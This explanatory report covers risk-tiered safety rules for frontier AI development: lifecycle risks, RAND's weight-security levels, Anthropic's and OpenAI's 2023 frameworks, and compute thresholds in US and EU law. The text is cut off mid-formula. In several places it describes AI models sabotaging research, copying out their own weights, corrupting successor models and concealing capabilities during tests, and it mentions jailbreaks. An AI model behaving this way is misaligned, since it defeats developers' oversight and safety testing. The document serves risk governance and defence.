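# Risk-tiered safety requirements for developing frontier AI models

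## How a tiered rule works and which stages of development it covers

A risk-tiered safety requirement sorts AI models into levels of estimated risk and attaches a fixed set of controls to each level, with stricter controls at higher levels. Such rules mostly concern frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Two American developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, published the first of these rules in late 2023, and more than a dozen companies followed, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). The Forum is an industry body, and both companies are members. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since taken up parts of the idea.

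Most products are checked for safety just before they are sold. This works for cars because the danger falls on the people who will drive them. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities, explains why a check at that point comes too late for a frontier model. Before any customer uses the model, someone can steal it, an employee can misuse it, or it can take harmful actions on its own. Many tiered rules therefore also cover development. They can govern whether training continues, which staff may use the model and how well the company guards it.

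### The life of a frontier model

Development starts with pretraining. The developer feeds a neural network a huge amount of text, images and other data, and a training program adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections. This takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that governments commissioned after the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park.

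The main danger at this stage is theft. The weights are a file, and whoever holds the file more or less holds the model. The research organisation RAND notes in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train, while running a frontier model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). A thief pays only the running cost. The developer also can't get the model back, and RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked for good. METR adds that a company can end the danger of using a model by no longer using it, but if it only stops training, the weights are still on its servers and still worth stealing.

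Post-training makes the raw model useful. Developers train it further on chosen examples and apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a person or a program rewards good attempts. They also teach it to refuse dangerous requests. Bengio and colleagues report that recent gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer during use, rather than from larger models alone. A test at the end of pretraining can therefore miss much of what the finished model can do.

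Reinforcement learning may also give a model tools and a computer environment to work in, which could let the model itself take harmful actions. METR warns that even during training, a model could try to sabotage research or copy its own weights out of the company. The developer can stop the run and return to an earlier saved version, but this doesn't undo anything the model has already done outside its test environment.

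The next stage is internal deployment, in which the developer's own staff and systems use the model before or without public release. This stage can last months. GPT-4 was used internally for about six months, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was available to staff for at least six weeks before the company announced it. Internal models often have access to training systems, security controls and unpublished code. Some staff use "helpful-only" versions, which lack the usual refusals.

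During internal use, Delaney and colleagues worry about employees who misuse or steal the model and about the model misbehaving unprompted. They are less concerned about outside hackers, since a model in internal use is probably no easier to steal than one on sale to the public. The harm that is hardest to reverse at this stage is sabotage of later models. A person or a model could corrupt the training data for the next generation, and the damage could compound before anyone noticed. The developer can quickly withdraw the model from staff, but finding out what it did to its successor is harder. Outsiders are poorly placed to help. Kwon and Casper (2026) observe in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that internal models don't face the public scrutiny that pushes companies to fix released ones.

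External deployment gives customers or the public access to the model, usually through an online service. Misuse by outsiders becomes the obvious worry, and users keep finding "jailbreaks", which are requests worded to get past the model's refusals. The developer can still correct much of this by closing accounts, adding filters or withdrawing the service. But if it releases the weights for anyone to download, it cannot undo the release, and there is no longer any point in guarding its own copies.

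### Trigger, test, controls, decision

A tiered rule has four parts. The trigger is the fact about a model that moves it into a higher tier, which may be the amount of computation used in training, a measured capability or an estimate of risk. The test is the procedure that shows whether a model has met the trigger. Measuring computation takes little more than counting, while testing capability may involve exams, simulated attacks, or trials that compare people working with and without the model. The controls are the measures required once a model enters a tier, such as stronger security for the weights, limits on who may use the model, monitoring, review by senior staff, or a halt to training. The fourth part is the person or body that decides which tier a model belongs in and whether work may continue.

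The decision-maker can change with the tier. NVIDIA scores models from MR1 to MR5. According to Bengio and colleagues, engineering teams document the results for the lowest scores, the head of a business unit must approve an MR4 model, and an independent committee must approve an MR5 model.

For example, a hypothetical rule might cover one danger, breaking into computer networks, and test for it with 50 simulated break-ins. The developer would run the test after pretraining, at intervals during post-training, and again before each expansion of the model's use.

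| Tier | Trigger (break-ins completed) | Controls | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–9 | Ordinary company security; any employee may use the model | The engineering team |
| 2 | 10–29 | Weights guarded against criminal gangs and insiders; named staff only; monitoring of all use | A senior executive |
| 3 | 30–50 | Training halts until the weights have protection against state hackers; internal use only on isolated systems; no release without a fresh review | A safety committee that reports to the board |

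If a small model that cost $100,000 to train completes one break-in, it falls in tier 1. The engineers file the result and work continues the same day. If a mid-sized model that cost $20 million to train completes 14 break-ins, an executive has to sign off, the security team needs three weeks to move the weights to better-guarded servers, and most staff lose access.

The very large model cost $1 billion. After pretraining, it completes 22 break-ins, which puts it in tier 2 with the medium-sized model. Halfway through reinforcement learning on programming tasks, it completes 37, and training stops. If the company had tested only at the end of pretraining, the model would have gone through the rest of its development under tier 2 controls. If the only test had come just before release, staff might already have been using the model for months.

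### Size, capability and risk

In this debate, a model's size often loosely means how many weights it has or how much computation went into training it. Its capability is what it can do. Its risk is the probability and severity of the harm it may lead to, a definition that *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) summarises from an international safety standard. Because the three tend to rise together, some rules use a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which stricter duties begin.

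But a model can become more capable without getting larger. Suppose the developer of the middling model trains it for another month on computer-security exercises, and it now completes 31 break-ins. It now belongs in tier 3, although it has exactly as many weights as before. A small model can also gain much of a large one's skill if the developer trains it on the larger model's answers, a method called distillation.

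Risk also depends on more than a model's capability. The same model poses less risk when five engineers use it on a disconnected machine than when five thousand employees use it with access to the company's training systems. The Frontier Model Forum says more generally that a dangerous capability does not guarantee harm in the setting where the developer plans to use the model. Risk can also grow while the weights stay the same. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a study that grades companies' written rules, notes that new methods of attack, or better software built around a model, can make existing safeguards inadequate.

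Size is an easy trigger to measure, and a developer knows it roughly before training begins, but it is a crude guide to danger. Risk is what people care about, yet nobody can measure it directly. Nuclear engineers can estimate failure rates from long records of component failures. AI developers have no such records, and the Forum concedes that their risk estimates are mostly qualitative. Capability is easier to measure than risk and a better guide to danger than size, and most company tiers are based on it.

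### Inherent and residual risk

Inherent risk is the risk before safeguards, and residual risk is what remains after them. As an invented example, suppose that without safeguards, ten attacks a year on a hospital's computers would succeed because of a model's help. The inherent risk is ten successful attacks a year. If refusals, filters and account checks stop nine of them, the residual risk is one. If a new jailbreak spreads and the safeguards then stop only half, the residual risk rises to five, although the model hasn't changed.

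Someone who steals the weights can remove the model's refusals by further training and run it without the developer's filters or account checks. The residual risk from a stolen copy is therefore the same as the inherent risk. Security of the weights appears early in most tiered rules mainly because the other safeguards depend on it.

Companies commonly use the two kinds of risk in sequence. According to the Frontier Model Forum, a model that reaches a capability threshold could enable severe harm without safeguards. The developer adds safeguards, then judges whether the remaining risk is low enough to proceed with training or release. It may set out that judgement in a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

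*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper that applies the practice of safety-critical industries to AI, makes a "risk owner" responsible for the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. The owner either accepts this risk or commits more resources to reducing it. In AI the owner is normally the developer, which also wants to finish the model. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, if a developer never states how much risk it will tolerate, outsiders can only infer this from the safeguards it chooses. Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for checking a developer's acceptance of risk before release.

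### RAND's five security levels

A rule that only requires "better security" is too vague. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, AI companies and the security industry, and proposed five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each defined by the attackers it should withstand. Each level includes the requirements of the levels below it. The levels apply wherever the model weights are in use, from the training cluster to a customer's own machines.

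| Level | Attackers the protection should stop | Examples of what the level adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Login with a second proof of identity; access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers; security reviews by outsiders |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and the company's own insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights but not easily copy them; several people must approve sensitive access |
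| SL4 | Most standard operations by state-backed groups and intelligence agencies | Isolated storage; hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage with no outside connection; supervised access for everyone |

The speed limit at SL4 relies on the size of frontier models, whose weights fill terabytes. At one megabyte a second, a two-terabyte file would take about 23 days to copy out. RAND's experts disagreed about this measure. Some called it very useful, while others called it ineffective and damaging to normal work. They largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, but their views on the top levels ranged from believing that SL3 measures would stop everybody to believing that no system could seriously hinder the strongest states.

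RAND judged SL5 impossible to achieve in 2024. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes later work towards a standard for it. In *Security*, an undated talk on the website of the research group FAR.AI, the speaker guessed that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, but stressed that no company states this publicly.

### Why grade the controls at all

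The case for tiers is that strict controls are expensive and most models do not need them, so a single standard would be either too expensive for harmless models or too weak for the few dangerous ones. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's scale of security levels from model weights to research know-how. It describes the bottom two levels as ordinary good practice with a minimal operational burden. At the top two, a company may have to put researchers in shielded rooms, divide them into groups that cannot share their work, and restrict their travel. It may also need help from the government. These measures would be excessive for a model that summarises emails.

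A tiered rule works only if developers place models in the right tier, and a developer can place a model too high or too low. It may place a model too low because its testers did not try hard enough to draw out what the model can do, or because the model gained skill after the test. Bengio and colleagues also report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability may not show up in the results. The model is then used, or stored on a server, with protection meant for a less dangerous one.

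The developer may also place a model too high. It then loses months and money on protection that nobody needed, and customers wait for a harmless product. The Frontier Model Forum worries that a developer who follows a strict standard may fall behind others with weaker safeguards.

Underrating a model is harder to repair than overrating it. If a model is overrated, the company loses months but can move it down a tier as soon as better evidence arrives. If a model is underrated and its weights are stolen, the company cannot recall them. This argues for a safety buffer, a gap between the test result that triggers action and the capability that would be dangerous. In the invented rule, if real danger begins at 30 break-ins, the developer might start tier 3 at 24. It would then halt work on a model that completes 26 to add protection the model does not yet need, and a wider buffer would make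 such unnecessary halts more common.

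## 2023: the first written risk levels

The companies that wrote the first risk levels in 2023 had no numerical threshold for danger, such as the hypothetical 30 break-ins, because nobody had yet built a model that they thought belonged in the upper tiers. Anthropic borrowed its structure from the biosafety levels that laboratories had long used for handling germs.

American laboratories sort work with microbes into four biosafety levels, BSL-1 to BSL-4. Before work begins, the laboratory chooses a level based on how easily the organism infects people, how ill it makes them, how it spreads and whether a vaccine or treatment exists. The procedure matters too, because growing a microbe in large volumes can require a higher level than routinely testing it.

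At BSL-1, staff handle microbes that don't normally make healthy adults ill, such as harmless strains of *E. coli*, on an open bench with ordinary hygiene. BSL-2 is for microbes that cause disease but seldom spread through the air, such as salmonella. The laboratory restricts entry, and staff use a ventilated cabinet for work that might create a fine spray. BSL-3 is for microbes that can cause serious or fatal disease when inhaled, such as the tuberculosis bacterium. The laboratory adds two sets of self-closing doors and keeps air flowing inwards. At BSL-4, which covers viruses such as Ebola and Marburg, staff work in an isolated zone, either in full-body suits with their own air supply or through gloves fixed into a sealed cabinet.

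### Anthropic's AI Safety Levels

On 19 September 2023, Anthropic (2023) published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs) modelled "loosely" on the biosafety levels. "Scaling" here means making models more capable, through more computation or better methods. The testing group ARC Evals, which later became METR, helped write the policy, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely*.

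Anthropic limited the policy to catastrophes, defined as harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, directly caused by a model and impossible without it. Each level has containment requirements for the dangers of merely having the model, which might be stolen or escape, and deployment requirements for the dangers of using it, including use by Anthropic's own staff.

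| Level | What puts a model there | Containment duties | Deployment duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | No risk of catastrophe, as with a chess program or a language model from 2018 | None | None |
| ASL-2 | Early signs of dangerous abilities, but nothing likely to cause a catastrophe | Security against opportunistic attackers; tests for signs of ASL-3 | A published description of the model; rules of use; training to refuse harmful requests; filters |
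| ASL-3 | A substantial increase in the risk of catastrophic misuse, or early signs that the model can copy and sustain itself | Security that non-state attackers are unlikely to defeat and that states could defeat only at significant expense; training methods shared only with staff who need them | Experts try to obtain catastrophic help and fail; automatic detection of misuse; logs kept for at least 30 days |
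| ASL-4 (a guess) | The main source of national-security risk in a field such as cyberattacks, or the ability to survive and copy itself in the real world | Security beyond that of the strongest technology companies | Monitoring that can trigger a shutdown; positive evidence that the model won't undermine safety measures; outside audits |

Anthropic placed Claude 2, its best model at the time, in ASL-2. A model at this level might provide information about biological weapons that a search engine would not find, but not reliably enough to be useful in practice.

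For ASL-3, Anthropic compared what a person could do with the model to what they could do with search engines and textbooks. A model could move down a level if society's defences improved. Anthropic did not count other companies' models in this baseline, because each developer could then excuse its own dangerous model by pointing to another company's.

The ASL-3 definition also covered abilities that someone could bring out with further work costing less than 1% as much as the original training. A thief could remove a model's refusals for less than that, so Anthropic ignored refusals and assigned the level by inherent risk. The expert attack before deployment tested residual risk, with the refusals and filters switched on. Anthropic expected the attack to take at least many dozens of hours for each subject.

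Anthropic wrote a concrete test for self-copying. Each task should take a human expert between two and eight hours, and the model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts. Anthropic set the bar this low because it reasoned that a developer could probably turn a 10% success rate into a much higher one without great difficulty. Passing half the tasks triggered ASL-3. One of the five sample tasks was to set up a counterfeit of Anthropic's online service to steal customers' access keys. Another was to write a worm, a self-spreading program, that could move between poorly protected machines.

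Anthropic left ASL-4 undefined, apart from the guesses in the table, and committed to define it before training any ASL-3 model. If the company reached ASL-3 before defining ASL-4, it would have to wait.

### The promise to pause

Anthropic promised to pause training, delay deployment, or both whenever it became able to make more capable models before it could meet the requirements of the corresponding level. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a reply to the British government, the company called this perhaps the most notable part of the policy.

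Under the policy, if a test gave a warning and the containment measures for the next level were ready, staff would activate them and training could continue. If the measures weren't ready, training would stop while staff worked out whether the test had been too sensitive. After a false alarm, the company would write a better test, update the policy and resume training. If the model really was close to the next level, the company would have to define that level and put its containment in place before resuming.

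Anthropic also planned for a model passing the next level before anyone noticed. Staff would immediately lock down the weights, and senior officers, including the chief executive, would decide whether to delete them. The company said it would manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. A developer that needs revenue from its next model to pay for its chips may find it hard to keep a promise to pause.

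The policy also had an emergency exception. If, for example, a rogue state were scaling AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, Anthropic might substantially loosen its restrictions after consulting governments. Outside emergencies, the board could also change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an Anthropic governance body. The promise therefore depended on the company's willingness to keep it. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic dropped it in February 2026.

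### Where the laboratory analogy fails

A laboratory can choose the right room for a tuberculosis sample before it arrives, because doctors have recorded how the disease spreads and whom it kills. A developer starting a training run has only a forecast, because the model doesn't exist yet. The upper ASLs described systems that nobody had built, whereas the top biosafety levels contain pathogens that exist today. Anthropic acknowledged this difference and compared its position to "building the airplane while flying it".

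Laboratories sometimes face unknown organisms. When a new coronavirus appeared in early 2020, US guidance restricted growing it to BSL-3 conditions, partly because scientists already knew that related viruses were dangerous. AI developers can also learn from related models. Anthropic planned to forecast each model's abilities before training, and the UK government's *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* (2023) recommended testing earlier or similar models to learn how dangerous abilities grow with size. But a training run is meant to produce abilities that those models lacked. The closest comparison in biology is probably an experiment that deliberately alters a virus, because the scientists also can't be sure what they will get.

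The two systems also differ in the purpose of containment. A high-level biological laboratory is built mainly to keep germs from escaping. Anthropic thought an ASL-3 model would be unlikely to escape and survive by itself, so its ASL-3 containment measures were mostly meant to prevent theft of the model. Anthropic also warned that an ASL-4 model, unlike a bacterium, might recognise some tests and conceal what it could do.

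I would not conclude from this that the analogy was useless.

The idea of adding protection as danger rises carries over well enough to frontier AI, but developers have to replace the single classification at the start with repeated tests during training.

### How often to test during training

The right interval between tests depends on how much a model can improve in that time. Developers measure this improvement in effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for better algorithms. If a new method gets the same result from half the computation, a model trained with it counts as having used twice the computation it actually did.

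The following numbers are an illustration. Call the dangerous level of effective compute D and the level at which the warning test fires W. Suppose the developer tests the model after every 4-fold rise. In the worst case, the model falls just short of W at one test and has almost 4W by the next. Suppose also that later improvements, such as better tools or further training, are worth another 2-fold. The model could then perform as if it had 8W before anyone acted on a warning. To stay below the danger, 8W must be no more than D, so the warning must fire at one eighth of the dangerous level. For a test interval of k and later improvements worth m, the rule is:

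W ≤ D / (k × m)

If effective compute at the frontier grows 15-fold a year, a 4-fold rise takes log 4 / log 15 of a year, or about six months. Testing at every 2-fold rise would require a test about every three months, and the warning could then fire at one quarter of the dangerous level. More frequent testing costs more, but it narrows the range in which the warning stops a model that isn't yet dangerous.

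The yearly figure describes progress from one model to the next, but effective compute can grow much faster within a single training run. Suppose a 100-day run uses its chips at a steady rate and ends with eight times the effective compute of the last model tested. It passes the 4-fold mark on day 50. If the developer tested only every six months, the whole run could start and finish between tests.

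Anthropic included both kinds of interval in its policy. It would test after every 4-fold rise in effective compute, including during training, and every three months to catch improvements in tools and later training. It aimed for a 6-fold safety buffer, which puts the warning at about one sixth of the dangerous level of effective compute. Dividing this buffer by the 4-fold interval leaves a 1.5-fold margin, which Anthropic intended to let training continue while the tests ran. It suggested that higher risk levels might need tests at every 2-fold rise or a wider buffer.

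OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), published that December, set a shorter interval between tests. OpenAI planned to test before, during and after training, including after any increase of more than 2-fold in effective compute or any major algorithmic breakthrough. The framework set no numerical buffer.

The arithmetic is sound, but no developer knew D, the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous, and a test score does not show what fraction of D a model has reached. Anthropic chose the 50% pass mark in its self-copying test to provide the buffer and called it conservative. It did not show that a model at that mark had only a sixth of D, so the 6-fold figure is better read as a design target than as a measurement.

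### OpenAI's two cut-offs

Anthropic gave each model one overall level, while OpenAI scored each model as low, medium, high or critical in four separate categories: cybersecurity, persuasion, autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. For CBRN threats, a low-scoring model is about as useful as a textbook or search engine, and a medium-scoring model gives meaningful help to people who are already experts. A high-scoring model could give someone with basic training, such as an introductory university biology course, enough help to create a known threat, and a model scored as critical could give anyone that much help.

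OpenAI scored models before and after safeguards. It could release a model only if the score after safeguards was medium or below, and develop it further only if that score was high or below. If a model scored critical in cybersecurity before safeguards and high after them, OpenAI could keep training it but not release it.

Using the score after safeguards is harder to defend for training decisions than for release decisions, because refusals and filters do little once someone has stolen the weights. OpenAI partly addressed this by basing its security requirements on the score before safeguards. For models rated critical before safeguards, it also wanted dependable evidence that they would not begin critically dangerous tasks without explicit instructions.

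OpenAI's rules on internal use were looser than Anthropic's. The company defined deployment as release for outside use, so the medium cut-off did not stop employees from using a model that scored high after safeguards. It said only that stronger security might include limiting access to named people or restricted environments.

OpenAI was stricter in one respect, since a forecast alone could trigger action. In one of its examples, staff discover a better way of prompting models and expect the next model to reach "critical" in cybersecurity within six months. The company then stops training that model until it has safeguards that would lower the score to "high". A Safety Advisory Group would examine such evidence and make recommendations, the chief executive or a delegate would decide, and the board could reverse the decision.

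OpenAI called its thresholds speculative. On the day of publication, its head of preparedness, Aleksander Madry, told Axios, "We really need to have science" (*OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk*, 2023). In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, the blogger thezvi was glad that the framework existed but found it vague in several places and thought the critical thresholds were too high. The complaint about thresholds is serious for a rule about training because, if the critical level is set too high, the rule allows development to continue after a model is already dangerous.

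### Proposals from METR and the British government

A week after Anthropic's policy appeared, ARC Evals (now METR) published a general model for such policies in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). ARC Evals said a developer should state which abilities its current protections could not handle, what those protections were, how it would test for warning signs of those abilities, and what it would do if a model developed them. The developer should also give outsiders some way to check that it was keeping its commitments.

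The group hoped the proposal would appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium on AI development and to people who thought it was too early to worry. If the tests were accurate, development would stop when dangerous abilities appeared and continue when they didn't. But METR conceded that nobody could be sure of building tests that caught danger early without constantly raising false alarms.

It also included an escape clause in case careful developers paused and careless ones did not. A developer could continue if it judged the risk from its rivals to be unacceptably high and had exhausted the alternatives, including lobbying hard for regulation. It would then have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe. This requirement was presumably meant to make the exception embarrassing to use, but the developer would still decide whether to use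 it. The group expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and did not want them to replace regulation.

The British government published its guidance on "responsible capability scaling" in October 2023, shortly before the Bletchley Park summit. The government asked developers to assess risks before training as well as before release, set thresholds in advance, attach safeguards to each one and prepare to pause if the safeguards weren't ready. It wanted thresholds specific enough that different observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had crossed one. It also suggested safety buffers below the most worrying thresholds.

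The guidance separated continued training, small-scale internal use, public release, access to tools and the release of weights, because a given threshold might require different safeguards at each stage. It recommended that developers inform the authorities when a model reached a threshold, and again before deployment once they had reassessed the remaining risk. The government described the document as a menu of emerging practices, not mandatory policy.

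### If-then commitments and the case for starting early

Holden Karnofsky, who had helped to develop these ideas in 2023, described their common form in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). An if-then commitment requires that if a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place, delaying deployment or development if necessary. His main example was a model whose advice could give a malicious person a substantial chance of building and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The developer could offer such a model only if a determined user would reliably fail to get that advice, and could store it only if terrorists were highly unlikely to obtain the weights.

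People can agree to this without agreeing on when such a model will arrive. Someone who expects it next year gets safeguards soon, while someone who thinks it will never arrive agrees to little more than some testing. If the tests raise false alarms, the agreement is less balanced, because the sceptic then faces delays as well.

The 2023 policies set their thresholds without evidence comparable to what mature industries require. The American nuclear regulator uses numerical estimates of the risk of reactor core damage, and drug companies generally have to test a medicine's benefits and side effects before they can sell it. One critic on the forum LessWrong titled a post "Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong". *Responsible Scaling Policies* (elifland, 2023) lists it alongside another post called "RSPs are pauses done right".

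In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) accepted that the policies were vague and poorly justified by those standards. He argued that developers should adopt them anyway and improve them through use, as technology companies do with early products. Good evidence about a dangerous model may not be available until the model exists, and other industries took decades to develop their methods. He thought the likely alternative to a rough commitment was no commitment. He also thought critics should instead ask how often companies revised their policies and whether they resolved the open questions. Karnofsky disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president and has financial exposure to both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

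His argument works well against people who would delay any rule until the science improves, but less well against those who would delay development instead. A nuclear company without a credible safety analysis isn't allowed to run the reactor while it improves the analysis. Karnofsky considered such a delay in AI development unattractive and unrealistic because it could last for decades, so much of the disagreement is about whether anyone could make developers wait.

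A company that can revise its rules quickly can make them stricter as it learns, but it can also relax a rule that has become burdensome. The comparison with products tends to obscure this risk. Laws are harder to change, and Karnofsky saw this as a reason for governments to start with broad duties, such as publishing a risk policy and submitting to outside audits, and to leave the details to companies for now.

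## 2023 to 2025: training compute as the trigger, and why the largest models face the strictest review

Even a law made of broad duties has to state whom it covers. In 2023 there was no agreed test for whether a model was dangerous, so most lawmakers used training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that chips carry out while training a model. It is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. Because the totals are so large, people write them in shorthand, where 1e25 means a 1 followed by 25 zeros.

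### The case for starting at the top

Developers have usually got better models by using more compute to train them. As training compute rises, along with model size and the amount of data, the model makes smaller errors in predicting text it has not seen, a pattern researchers call a scaling law. (Perplexity, which could also serve as a trigger, is the same error on another scale.) Smaller errors tend to bring better performance on practical tasks. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, add that people use a capable model more widely and rely on it more, so more is at stake when it fails. They defend compute thresholds but admit that compute is only loosely related to error, error to capability, and capability to risk.

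Practical abilities can also arrive abruptly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, gives the example of arithmetic. Early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero, and performance then jumped well above chance at about 2e22 FLOP. Some researchers think such jumps come from the scoring, because a test that rewards only exact answers hides gradual improvement. Even if they are right, that doesn't help a safety team much, because a program that almost breaks into a bank still fails, and the team may see nothing alarming until the first success.

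The main reason to review the largest models most strictly is that if a new dangerous ability appears, it will probably appear in them first. A model trained with a tenth of the frontier's compute will mostly have abilities that people have already seen in other models, but the largest model has no such precedent. When the new ability appears, the safeguards will still be those built for earlier models.

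Developers can also estimate a model's training compute before the model exists, which no capability test allows. They have to book the chips in advance anyway. Heim and Koessler point out that developers can therefore have strong security in place on the first day of training, and that the cloud provider renting out the chips can check the total without seeing the data or the code. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, proposes that developers notify the regulator when they commit resources to pretraining.

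A high threshold also exempts nearly all developers. Heim and Koessler estimated that a training run of 1e25 operations costs about $7 million and one of 1e26 about $70 million. They assumed a low rental price for chips and left out staff and earlier experiments, so actual costs are higher. Few universities or small firms spend that much on one training run, so a regulator with a small staff can concentrate on the few companies that do.

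### Calculating training compute

A rule of thumb gives the total for most language models:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights. For each token, the chips perform about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, about the size of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, therefore takes 6 × (4e11) × (1.5e13) = 3.6e25 FLOP. This is 3.6 times the European Union's threshold of 1e25 and about a third of the 1e26 used in American rules. At Heim and Koessler's prices, the training would cost about $25 million.

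The developer can check the answer by counting chips. One Nvidia A100 chip at full speed performs about 1.9e20 operations in a week, so the run needs about 190,000 chip-weeks. With 20,000 chips, it would take nine and a half weeks at full speed, or about 24 weeks at an average of 40% of full speed. The formula needs adjusting for models that use only some of their parameters on each token, and Erben and colleagues call for a standard method. An error of 20% hardly matters for a model at 3.6e25 but would matter for one at 9e24.

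A bigger disagreement is over which compute to count. The AI Act's total includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. Heim and Koessler would count only pretraining, partly because fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total and companies fine-tune their models constantly. Their approach was reasonable in 2024, but it became harder to defend once developers began using large amounts of compute for reinforcement learning.

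### Whom the laws cover

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes the American and European thresholds as they stood at the end of 2024. California and New York have since passed their own laws.

| Rule | Compute threshold | Money threshold | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Above 1e26; above 1e23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | None | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
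| EU AI Act (2024) | Above 1e25 | None | In force |
| California SB 1047 (2024) | Above 1e26, or fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3e25 | Training cost above $100 million, or fine-tuning cost above $10 million | Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
| California SB 53 (2025) | Above 1e26, including fine-tuning | Yearly revenue above $500 million for most duties | In force |
| New York RAISE Act (2025) | Above 1e26 | Yearly revenue above $500 million | Takes effect in January 2027 |

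Of these rules, only the AI Act would cover the 3.6e25 FLOP model in the example. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 1e25 FLOP poses "systemic risk", which gives its developer duties such as testing and security. The Commission can also designate a smaller model based on other evidence, including benchmarks, and can change the threshold.

Pistillo and Villalobos counted around 20 models above 1e25 FLOP at the end of 2024 and knew of none above 1e26. The executive order's main reporting duty therefore targeted the next generation of models, while the European rule already covered the current one.

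In his veto message on SB 1047, Newsom asked whether a law should depend on a model's cost and computation or on its actual risks. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), published by a working group he had set up, accepted that thresholds are imperfect because they draw a sharp boundary while most risks rise gradually. It described a usable threshold as a compromise between what deserves scrutiny and what officials can measure. A year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, which has the same 1e26 compute threshold as SB 1047.

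Replacing the training-cost test with a revenue test protects small businesses from paperwork, but revenue is a poor guide to which models are dangerous. Suppose a new company with no product raises $5 billion from investors and spends $300 million training a model with 2e26 FLOP. SB 1047 would have covered the company, but under SB 53 it escapes most duties until it has sales, although the loss of its weights would be as dangerous as the loss of an established rival's. New York made a similar change. The version its legislature passed in June 2025 applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computation, but negotiations with the governor replaced this with a revenue test.

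Lawmakers can also base developers' duties on training compute. The law-journal article describes a 2024 proposal, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, under which developers of smaller models would register and run benchmarks, while developers of larger ones would need an approved safety plan and a permit before training. Other proposals add a compute limit that nobody may exceed without a special exception.

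### Lighter rules below the frontier

A developer behind the frontier still needs a way to notice that it is catching up. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a policy template for such companies that uses cheap capability tests instead of a compute threshold. The company's models must score below chosen thresholds on general benchmarks and on benchmarks related to biological and chemical weapons, hacking and AI research. They must also have had no special training on biological or chemical data. While both conditions hold, the company treats its models as safe to develop and release with respect to catastrophic risks.

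METR leaves the thresholds blank but gives reference scores. On one multiple-choice test about laboratory protocols, human experts score 79%, OpenAI's o1-preview 73.1% and its GPT-4o 57.4%. A cautious company might set its threshold at 50%.

Much heavier duties begin once a model reaches any of the thresholds. People without technical training attempt harmless tasks that stand in for weapons work, with and without the model. Before each increase in scale, the company writes a safety case for an outside body to approve. It repeats the full evaluation whenever effective compute rises fourfold, the interval Anthropic chose in 2023, and at least every six months. The company halts frontier development if it can't confirm within four weeks of starting an evaluation that its security matches the model's capabilities.

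This is a sensible way to spare small developers, because the expensive work starts only when a cheap test gives a reason for it. The thresholds need updating, though. METR's example places them below the best models of early 2024, and Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* estimates that frontier capabilities become widely available in less than a year. A company that still used the 2024 thresholds today would probably put ordinary models through the full process.

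### How a fixed threshold ages

Compute thresholds have a similar problem, because better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computation. If efficiency improves g-fold a year, a capability that first took C operations takes this much after t years:

C / gᵗ

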